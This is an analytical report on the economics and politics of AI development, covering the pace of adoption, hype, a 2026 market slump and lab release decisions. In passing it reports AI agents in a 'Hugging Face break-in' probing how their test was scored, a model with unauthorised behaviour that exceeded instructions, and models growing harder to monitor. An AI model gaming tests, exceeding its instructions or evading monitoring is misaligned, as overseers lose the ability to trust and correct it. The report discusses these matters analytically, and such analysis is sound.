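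An industry should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. The safest industries should therefore adopt first. Under fairly general conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are confident that a disaster won't happen.

If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes the potential damage grow faster, because more capable AI does more harm when something goes wrong. And when the future benefits are enormous, a short delay takes away only a small part of them. This challenges the idea that bigger benefits always justify more haste, although it concerns how fast industries should use AI rather than how fast labs should develop it.

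In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated falsehoods that harm democracy. Governments could correct this with a different tax for each industry. If that is impractical, they could ban the most dangerous uses of the technology until the risk is low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's dangers at the same speed however widely they use it. Joshua Gans (2024) finds that if people instead learn by using it, faster adoption becomes more attractive because harms come to light sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. This reasoning suits biased hiring software, which an employer can switch off, better than an AI that could permanently escape human control. Years without harm are also little evidence that such an AI would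 be safe if every model so far has been too weak to escape.

### The accelerationist view

Accelerationists think governments and labs should speed AI up, or at least stop holding it back. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, set out this view in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor and that AI would speed up science, medicine and economic growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

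JD Vance, the US vice-president, made a political case against delay at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He emphasized jobs and national strength more than medicine.

Andreessen's conclusion follows if AI has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, since delay would then cause deaths without preventing any. He argued in the first essay that AI isn't alive and has no goals, so the idea that it would decide to kill people is a "category error". That argument has looked weaker since the Hugging Face break-in. An AI doesn't have to be alive to do something harmful that its makers didn't want. If we count preventable deaths from delay as murder, we should also count those caused by haste.

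Bostrom is harder for supporters of a slowdown to rebut, because he accepts that the risk may be very high and still finds reasons to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits the paper's advice to reach AGI quickly, but the paper also recommends waiting for years when the starting risk is high and research is steadily reducing it.

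### Can people have the benefits without faster progress?

Slowing frontier development wouldn't stop hospitals and schools from using existing AI, and it might even leave more compute for them. In Gan's model, racing labs use 45% of their compute to serve customers, while labs under the common rule use almost 95%. Some medical advances also come from specialised systems rather than the general-purpose models that labs are racing to build. AlphaFold, for example, helps biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins.

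Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although doctors have drugs to treat it and bed nets help to prevent it. The main obstacles are money and delivery, so a more capable model wouldn't automatically save those people. This is a good answer to much of the argument that delaying AI would hurt poor people. Existing AI might help a nurse in a clinic without a doctor to recognise the disease sooner.

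This answer is weaker for cancer and ageing, where people need discoveries that nobody has made. Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world. Wider use also has its own dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even once they were known to harm learning.

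If existing or specialised AI made people live much longer, the case for hurrying to superintelligence would weaken. In Bostrom's scenario with AGI five years away, the best pause would be longer if the death rate fell to the level he expects from superintelligence before anyone launched it. The pause would grow from about four months to 1.3 years at a starting risk of 20%, and from 1.3 to 6.1 years at a starting risk of 50%. He also argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, most people alive today could expect to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence even if nobody launched it for 50 years.

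## What harm is done when expectations outrun the technology?

Overselling AI can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI development. A hospital that believes an exaggerated claim may rely on software that misses sick patients. Investors who believe such claims may pay for data centres that nobody needs, and when they change their minds, people who never used AI can lose savings or jobs.

Critics of AI hype define it differently. *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a worldwide fixation on AI and leaves open whether AI deserves the attention. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) counts as hype any claim about AI that neither sound experiments nor theory support. This comes close to overselling, but a claim can go beyond the evidence available at the time and still turn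 out to be true.

### Why do exaggerated claims spread?

Thais puts much of the blame on researchers and developers, who often test a system under tidy conditions and then describe the result as a general ability. The language model BERT, for example, scored well on a test of reasoning by picking up accidental patterns in the wording of the questions. Funders who want quick results also reward researchers for stressing what is new and playing down doubts about safety. In a more extreme case, according to Thais, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image recognition test in 2015 so that it could advertise a better score.

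Markelius and colleagues look at why people believe such claims. Developers often design chatbots to seem human, and users then credit them with understanding and judgement. Companies and governments invest because they fear missing out, and sellers label ordinary software "AI". People who should be able to spot exaggerated claims may also overstate their own knowledge of AI, as 40% of staff aged 18 to 26 had done in a LinkedIn report.

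Treating software as a person can also blur who is responsible for it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard from a passenger who had relied on wrong advice about fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

Describing AI in human terms isn't always an exaggeration, though. The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to explain without saying that the agents were trying to learn how their test was scored, and readers who refuse to talk about what an AI is trying to do might underestimate the danger.

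### Who gets hurt?

Thais gives two examples of organisations that relied on a system too early. In one, many American hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. The study didn't measure how many people these errors harmed, but a nurse who answers seven false alarms for every real one has less time for other patients. Epic later revised the tool.

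The other example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helped officials choose families to investigate for child mistreatment. Two years after the county began using it, researchers found that it was less accurate than reported and made more errors about Black families than about white ones. An investigation can end with a child being taken away, so a bad screening tool could harm these families much more than a bad chatbot could harm a customer.

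American regulators have acted against several companies:

- In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It said the chain's system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters.
- In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.
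- In September 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer.
- In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did most of them by hand.

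If the charges are true, Nate raised money through hype without advancing AI at all. The two settlements were small compared with what an AI company can raise, so they may not deter many others.

Some companies have withdrawn AI systems, or relied on them less, without a regulator's intervention. McDonald's ended a trial of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs in 2024. The payments company Klarna said that year that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 it started hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered, though it kept the chatbot. The companies lost some money and were embarrassed, but their reversals show that a customer can recover from overselling when the product is easy to replace.

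### Distorted research and diverted money

Exaggeration can also mislead researchers about which questions are still open. Thais points out that people who study whether predictive systems treat groups fairly often assume that the systems predict accurately. Making an inaccurate system fairer achieves little. Thais also argues that the belief that ever larger models would soon reach human-level ability drew money away from smaller models whose workings people could understand.

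Larger models have improved enormously since then, so the money wasn't wasted if the aim was more capable AI. But nobody knows what researchers would have found in the neglected areas with similar funding, and better-understood models might have been easier to make safe.

Thais also complains that companies working on AI safety attracted massive funding while groups dealing with present harms got little. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as safety funding. Anthropic, for example, describes itself as a safety company, but most of its money goes into building and serving models. Charitable funding for AI safety is tiny by comparison.

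Markelius and colleagues count the money and resources that AI uses as a cost of hype, because people could have used them for something else. They cite a claim that Taiwan paid farmers not to grow rice so that the chipmaker TSMC could have the water. AI hype probably had little to do with that, since the drought they describe was in 2021, when most of TSMC's chips went into phones and computers. Their own figures also suggest that water is a small problem nationally. Data centres used 626 billion litres in 2014, while American power stations drew nearly that much every 30 hours in 2015. A town can still run short if a large data centre opens there during a drought.

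### What if AI is powerful but slow to matter?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but they think its effects will take decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

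When factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI is at a similar early stage. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

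If they are right, overselling mostly means promising the gains too soon. Investors who expect the gains in three years may panic before the gains come. Society would also have more time to adapt than people who fear sudden change expect.

PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% of the companies expected to raise it, though many expected to wait years for a return.

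But some dangers don't depend on how fast customers adopt AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a lab's own test. A lab can also use AI for its own research, where METR found progress speeding up, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

### Have the sceptics been right?

Critics of AI hype can be wrong too. In Duarte (2024), *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*, the founder of a British AI literacy group saw signs in September 2024 that the bubble might be starting to burst. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In Marcus (2026), *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he argues that the end may finally be near, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. The table compares some optimistic and sceptical claims with what followed.

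| Claim | What followed |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015: self-driving is almost a solved problem | Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week by spring 2025, but most cars still need a driver |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them by 2025 |
| Marcus, 2023: generative AI might be a financial dud | Anthropic's sales reached $81 billion a year in 2026, but it still made an operating loss over the first nine months |
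| Thais, 2024: current language models are perhaps "of limited practical utility" | Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in 2026 as a year earlier |
| Duarte, 2024: the bubble may be starting to burst | Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025 |

The optimists in the table were mostly wrong about timing, which can still do harm. If medical students had avoided radiology because Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans.

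Sceptics often described the faults of existing systems accurately but expected them to last longer than they did. Markelius and colleagues cited Narayanan's point that there was no real-world evidence of AI turning rogue, which was fair in 2023 but no longer is after the break-ins of 2026. Marcus still has a case about reliability and profits, though his claim that the systems "remain poor at following instructions" is hard to reconcile with how much more customers now pay for them.

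### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Marcus wrote during a steep fall in AI shares. American stock indexes reached record highs on 6 October. Investors then began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, and in November they also worried that the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. On 20 November the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed down 3.7%, and the Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, fell 5.3%. An index of chipmakers lost 10.7% that day, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

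Prices reached their lowest point five days later. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that the chip index fell more than 43% below its June record during trading on 25 November. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, briefly fell 20% below its October record.

Share prices then recovered much of the loss within days. Over November, the S&P 500 fell 3.1% and the Nasdaq composite 3.8%, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). Chip shares recovered less. Nvidia was about 34% below its October record on 1 December, even after several days of gains, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

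These movements are poor evidence of what AI can do. Anthropic's shares fell 36% from their peak on 19 November to their low on 25 November, then rose 50% by 1 December. Its models and sales cannot have changed that much in twelve days. Investors were also reacting to tariffs and to a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job and then got it back. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), the analyst Derek Halpenny called Huang's return a "sideshow" and blamed higher interest rates, which make borrowing for data centres more expensive.

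### Did spending and progress fall too?

Spending had not fallen when share prices did. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all kept to their 2026 spending plans when they reported results in October, although investors were already selling. But PYMNTS cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data centre owners to announce a spending cut within six months.

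Lower share prices can slow construction by making money harder to raise. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is an extreme case. CNA reports that buyers of CoreWeave's existing bonds could earn almost 18% a year, so new lenders would probably want a similar return. Borrowing $1 billion for a data centre would cost $180 million a year in interest at 18%, compared with $60 million at 6%. A company that has to pay that much will build less. But Amazon still set out to borrow $13 billion on 1 December, so the slump was hurting indebted companies much more than rich ones.

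Voters may slow construction as much as investors do. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in building could threaten about 30% of the data centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

There was no sign that technical progress had slowed. At the start of December, American security agencies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of findings that AI companies had disclosed. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, notes that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and that the agencies saw no immediate widespread threat. The research must have begun before the slump, and so must the training of any model released that month. Any effect of the slump on AI progress will probably take a year or more to appear, because companies order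 chips and buildings long before they use them.

### What happened in the AI winters?

Investors and governments have lost faith in AI before. Markelius and colleagues describe two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up. In the 1960s the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Programs at the time could play draughts and solve well-defined puzzles but struggled with practical problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had disappointed, and the government cut its support.

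Interest returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that followed rules based on specialists' knowledge. One of them, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed and saved its owner a lot of money. But companies found it hard to write and maintain enough rules for complicated subjects. By the end of the 1980s, a second AI winter had begun, which lasted until the late 1990s or early 2000s.

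Progress continued through both winters, though slowly. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularised the method that developers still use to train neural networks, and by the late 1990s banks were using such networks to read cheques. Researchers also got faster computers without paying for their development, because offices and gamers were buying them. AI companies are now among the biggest buyers of the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money to develop better ones, so a bust could slow hardware progress more than the old winters did.

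A full return to the 1970s is unlikely, because AI now has paying customers who would keep using today's models even if nobody trained a better one. A long slowdown in compute growth would still matter a great deal. Suppose training compute would normally grow fivefold a year, but after a bust it grows by only 50% a year for three years. It would end up about 3.4 times as large as at the start, which normal growth would have achieved in nine months, so labs would be more than two years behind. The delay in capability could be shorter if researchers kept finding better algorithms, or longer if they lacked the compute to look for them.

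### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Some economists and investors think that bubbles are worth the losses. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Carlota Perez found that in earlier revolutions, such as railways and mass production, speculators poured money into a new technology and built too much of it. A crash followed, and later the rest of the economy put what they had built to use. Many investors in British railways lost heavily in the 1840s, for example, but trains still run on some of the lines. After the dot-com crash, companies that went online in the 2000s could use cheap fibre-optic cable that earlier investors had paid for.

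The economist and venture capitalist William Janeway argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that cautious investors would never fund enough new technology, because nobody can calculate the return while its uses are still unknown. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber add in *Boom* (2024) that a bubble helps people to coordinate, because shared excitement leads them all to go ahead at once. A power company will build a plant for data centres only if it expects someone to build them, and the data centres' owners will build only if they expect enough chips.

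AI may fit this pattern less well than railways do. Data centre buildings and power lines last for decades, but chips become outdated quickly. If chips give 40% more computing per dollar each year, a five-year-old chip provides less than a fifth of the computing that its original price would then buy. Much of what investors pay for now would therefore lose its value during a long slump.

Janeway thinks bubbles do most damage when they spread to banks and other lenders, because losses can then stop loans to healthy businesses. AI companies increasingly borrow to build, so the current boom is moving towards this more dangerous kind. The people who lose in a crash are often not the people who benefit later. Cheap computing ten years on does little to help a worker who loses her job in a recession. Perez herself thought the good years after a crash depended on governments reforming finance and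 spreading the gains, which they might not do.

Anyone who worries about catastrophic risk has a further objection to the argument, which counts cheap leftover infrastructure as a benefit. If that infrastructure is compute, it could be a harm by making it easier for careless people to build powerful AI.

### Would a bust make AI safer?

A bust would probably give people more time to prepare, since compute would grow more slowly. It could also leave fewer labs in the race. New companies and those with large debts would fail first, while Google could use its advertising income to keep going. In most race models, competitors take more care when there are fewer of them, although fewer companies would then control powerful AI.

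But the surviving labs might be more desperate. A lab close to bankruptcy could release a model before it finished testing, or cut research that brings in no revenue. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, taking money away from firms can make AI more dangerous when there are only a few of them, because each has less to spend on safety.

How a bust would affect the race also depends on which hopes collapse. In Gan's model, labs race harder when the prize for winning is large compared with the value of their ordinary business. A bust that made people doubt that transformative AI was near would shrink the prize and could slow the race, while one that only wiped out profits from customers could intensify it.

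Safety research would also lose money if share prices fell. Much of its funding comes from people who own shares in technology companies, and a co-founder's promise to give away 80% of a stake in Anthropic is worth half as much if the share price halves. Something similar happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable fund had promised about $160 million, including grants for AI safety, and its staff resigned and told recipients that it probably couldn't honour many of the promises. Capabilities research at the labs would lose money too, probably far more, but a lab can keep its best engineers on a smaller budget, while a small charity has to close if it loses its only donor.

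After a bust, bankrupt data centre owners would also sell or rent out their chips cheaply, and developers who could never have afforded them before might train powerful models. Universities and safety groups, many of which have complained for years that they lack compute, could buy them too. It isn't clear whether they or the developers would get more. The chips would also be available to any lab that found a much better algorithm, which is the hardware overhang problem again. And because AI now does part of the work of improving AI, cheap computing would let a surviving lab run more artificial researchers, an effect that a bust in 2023 would not have had.

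A bust could make it easier to agree on a common rule. Labs that can't afford to speed up lose little by promising not to, and they have less to spend on lobbying. A government that had to rescue an AI company could insist on safety conditions, although it would then also have a reason to want the company to grow. But politicians may lose interest once AI is no longer in the news. If Congress decided AI was a fad that had passed, it might put off the law that Amodei and his critics have been arguing about, and the labs could start growing again before Congress returned to it.

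## When should a lab publish, demonstrate or hold back?

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky advised AI companies to set up a regular process for deciding what to launch, what to publish and what to keep private, including whether to release a product that might add to hype and acceleration. Such a process has to weigh what the public and governments would learn against what competitors would gain.

### Five ways to reveal what AI can do

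| Act | What outsiders learn | What competitors gain |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch | How the model behaves in everyday use, including faults its makers missed | Proof of demand, a research tool, and answers to train their own models on |
| Capability demonstration | That AI can do something new, usually from examples the lab has picked | Knowledge that the feat is possible |
| Research paper | How a method works and how well it did in tests | The method, or enough of it to save months of searching |
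| Open model weights | Almost anything they have the skill to test | The model itself |
| Safety evaluation | Which dangerous things the model can do, and how it misbehaves | A yardstick, and hints about what to improve |

A product launch can help competitors even if it contains no new science. ChatGPT ran on a model much like those OpenAI already offered to programmers, but its launch showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot. Competitors can also train a cheaper model to imitate a launched model's answers, a technique called distillation.

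A demonstration is harder for outsiders to check than a paper, because the lab chooses what to show. But a paper gives away more, since it explains the method. In 2017, for example, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Safety methods can spread in the same way. Amodei counts on this when he says that once Anthropic publishes its safety research, other companies can adopt it.

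Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the lab can't take them back. Karnofsky thought releasing weights could add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. But open weights let outsiders do safety research, and Chen and colleagues used open models to test their automated researchers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so a lab that releases the weights of a two-year-old model gives competitors little they don't already have.

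A safety evaluation can show a government whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, without revealing to competitors how to build the model. Governments and companies need such results. Open Philanthropy notes that "if-then commitments", promises to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, depend on accurate evaluations. But a lab that tests its own models may leave out embarrassing results, and developers may start aiming for high scores on any test that measures ability well.

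### Christiano's case for sharing information

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that labs and evaluators should share much more about what language models can and can't do. He thought this would greatly reduce risk even if it also attracted investment. He had founded the organisation whose evaluation team later became METR, and he wrote the argument at that team's request, so he was defending work he had encouraged.

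Christiano argued that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. They may assume, for instance, that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. The people pushing AI forward fastest already had a good idea of what the models could do, so he thought everyone else would learn the most from new information. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing it at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

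He also thought that some kinds of acceleration partly cancel themselves out. Suppose researchers speed up AI by one day now by building better agents. They use up some of the easy improvements, so later progress is slower. Christiano guessed that this would give back about half a day, with a plausible range from nothing to 0.9 days. He thought a day was worth about twice as much later on, when safety researchers would have more powerful systems to study. If *b* is the number of days given back and *v* is how much more a later day is worth, the net gain, measured in present days, is

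*b* × *v* − 1.

With his figures this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm or good. The world loses the whole day if no time comes back, and gains the equivalent of 0.8 present days if 0.9 days come back. Christiano also expected time for making policy to become much more valuable as AI advanced, which would favour acceleration.

This argument is weaker for the present boom. Christiano thought that more and better compute speeds up later progress too, whereas better software slows it. Hype now helps to pay for data centres and chip factories, so much of the time lost to it may never be regained.

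Christiano and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky objected to flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers, while Christiano was mainly defending test results and frank descriptions of what models do well and badly. A lab could follow both men's advice by publishing its evaluations and keeping its training methods private. Their real disagreement is about how people react to accurate information. Karnofsky feared that people would hear only that AI is powerful and try to build it first, whereas Christiano thought clear evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend.

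Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall. But he rejected Christiano's further claim that agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of AI because people could follow each step of their work. He expected labs to train agents on whole tasks, which would mean more of the planning happened where people couldn't see it. Christiano answered that models did their cleverest work by imitating human reasoning in text.

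Both were partly right. Leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but labs also train them heavily by rewarding success. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This weakens Christiano's case for speeding up agents, but it gives outsiders more reason to want evaluations, because they can't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

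Karnofsky later moved closer to Christiano's view. By July 2025 he was working at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* lists ways he thinks a frontier lab can reduce risk, including gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It feared that people would use the program for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

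The delay did OpenAI little harm, because it had no product to sell yet. Competitors didn't slow down. In August, Nvidia announced a similar model more than five times as large, and two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of GPT-2, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000. Headlines about a program too dangerous to release made GPT-2 far more famous than an ordinary research paper would have.

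When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been smaller than OpenAI feared, or the delay may have helped by giving researchers nine months to work on detecting machine-written text. We can't tell which from this case, but it shows that withholding a model can create hype. OpenAI had publicly described what GPT-2 could do, so competitors knew what to aim for.

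### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. In a March 2023 statement, the company said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that it was also careful about demonstrations. It launched Claude that month, after other companies' models had come closer to it in capability.

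By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won most of the public's attention. Anthropic had given up the chance to launch first, though nobody knows how Claude would have done. The loss wasn't permanent, since Anthropic's sales later grew enormously.

Anthropic may have delayed the chatbot boom by a few months by holding Claude back in the summer of 2022. If Claude had alarmed Google then, as ChatGPT did that winter, the race would have started about half a year earlier. But Anthropic's restraint didn't make OpenAI wait. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to hurry ChatGPT out, even though Anthropic had decided against a launch.

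Anthropic didn't stay behind the frontier for long either. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised that the model beat GPT-4 on most common tests.

### Finished models that stayed private

Even a short delay can be hard for a lab. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei gave them time for more tests while competitors were preparing their own models and he was closing a large investment round. After nearly a week, the staff concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

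Anthropic held back its Mythos model for much longer, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as later writing that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, competitors kept advancing while Anthropic waited. An unauthorised group also got access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

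Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout the delay in its public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* dates their first use of it to 24 February and argues that the company should have released the model soon after training it. It says the delay left the public with an outdated idea of what AI could do while Anthropic could use the new model to build its successor.

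OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Outsiders can't easily tell how much stopping the rollout hurt OpenAI, because the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. It said the wider pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

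There is no clear sign that competitors waited for OpenAI. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It delayed training another model that autumn, but it cited security as the reason. OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed similar standards. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

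### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced two voluntary steps alongside his proposals for a federal AI law. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, researchers could still use it for alignment, security and other safety work.

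Amodei said the training delay would give Anthropic time to improve its security and its models' alignment. According to the Associated Press story carried by WPXI, he added that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Lifland expects the two steps to delay dangerous AI by only days or weeks.

The cost to Anthropic could be larger. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so releasing a model late could reduce sales. But many customers will keep paying for the current model during a six-week delay unless a competitor offers a better one.

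It is too early to know whether they will slow down. On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no timeline or numerical limit. OpenAI did promise to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. These figures could show governments and competitors how fast OpenAI is advancing without revealing its methods. Gan's model gives little reason to expect one lab's small delay to slow the others.

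### What can the share price tell us?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. One could take this as proof that investors reward caution, or that caution makes good advertising, but they had other reasons to buy that day. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) lists several:

- MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the market closed, so index funds had to buy the shares.
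- Several investment banks had just started covering the company and recommended buying.
- The price had recently fallen below the $83 that investors paid in the public offering, which attracted bargain hunters.

CFi.CN also gives some credit to Amodei's essay and new security measures. But EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day. Subtracting a typical index effect wouldn't isolate the essay's influence either, because joining an index doesn't always raise a company's share price. SpaceX's shares, for example, fell almost 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

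The shares were also still rebounding from their November low. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, 64% above the low reached eight days earlier.

Investors also already knew part of the news. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told them in October that it was delaying a new model's training by more than a month.

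Even if the essay raised Anthropic's share price, investors may not have been rewarding caution. They may have hoped that the law Amodei proposed would hold back smaller competitors, or taken his warning that AI might soon build its own successor as a sign that Anthropic's technology was good. To learn more, a researcher would have to compare how share prices moved after many such announcements with how similar companies' shares moved on the same days, but Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days.

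### Is announced restraint another kind of hype?

Tech Trenches argues that the November delay belongs with the many alarming statements AI companies have made close to product launches and share sales. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Its existing products kept shipping on time. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly accuses Anthropic of building a story about safety that strengthens its market position.

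The timing proves little, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost anything it says will come close to a launch. Better models could also cause both the launches and the warnings. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he wanted to speak more forcefully because AI systems were becoming more powerful.

Anthropic probably did delay the training, because a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, though David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. But sincerity doesn't settle the question, because a true announcement can attract as much attention and money as a false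 one.

Karnofsky suggested asking whether a company could justify the same decision just by wanting to succeed commercially. Anthropic's silence about Claude in 2022 is hard to justify that way, since the company gave up a possible lead and got almost no publicity in return. Holding back GPT-2 is easier to justify, because OpenAI had no sales to lose and gained a lot of fame. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was careful but also made commercial sense, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The test helps us judge how strongly a decision is evidence of a company's motives, but a decision that is good for business can still make people safer.

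Outside checks would help more than guesses about motives. After an earlier round of pauses at Anthropic, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. For example, Anthropic could give an outside auditor its training schedule in advance and keep a record of every project that used a new model during the 14-day wait. Amodei has suggested that evaluators could judge which research counts as safety work. But Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

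### What does secrecy hide?

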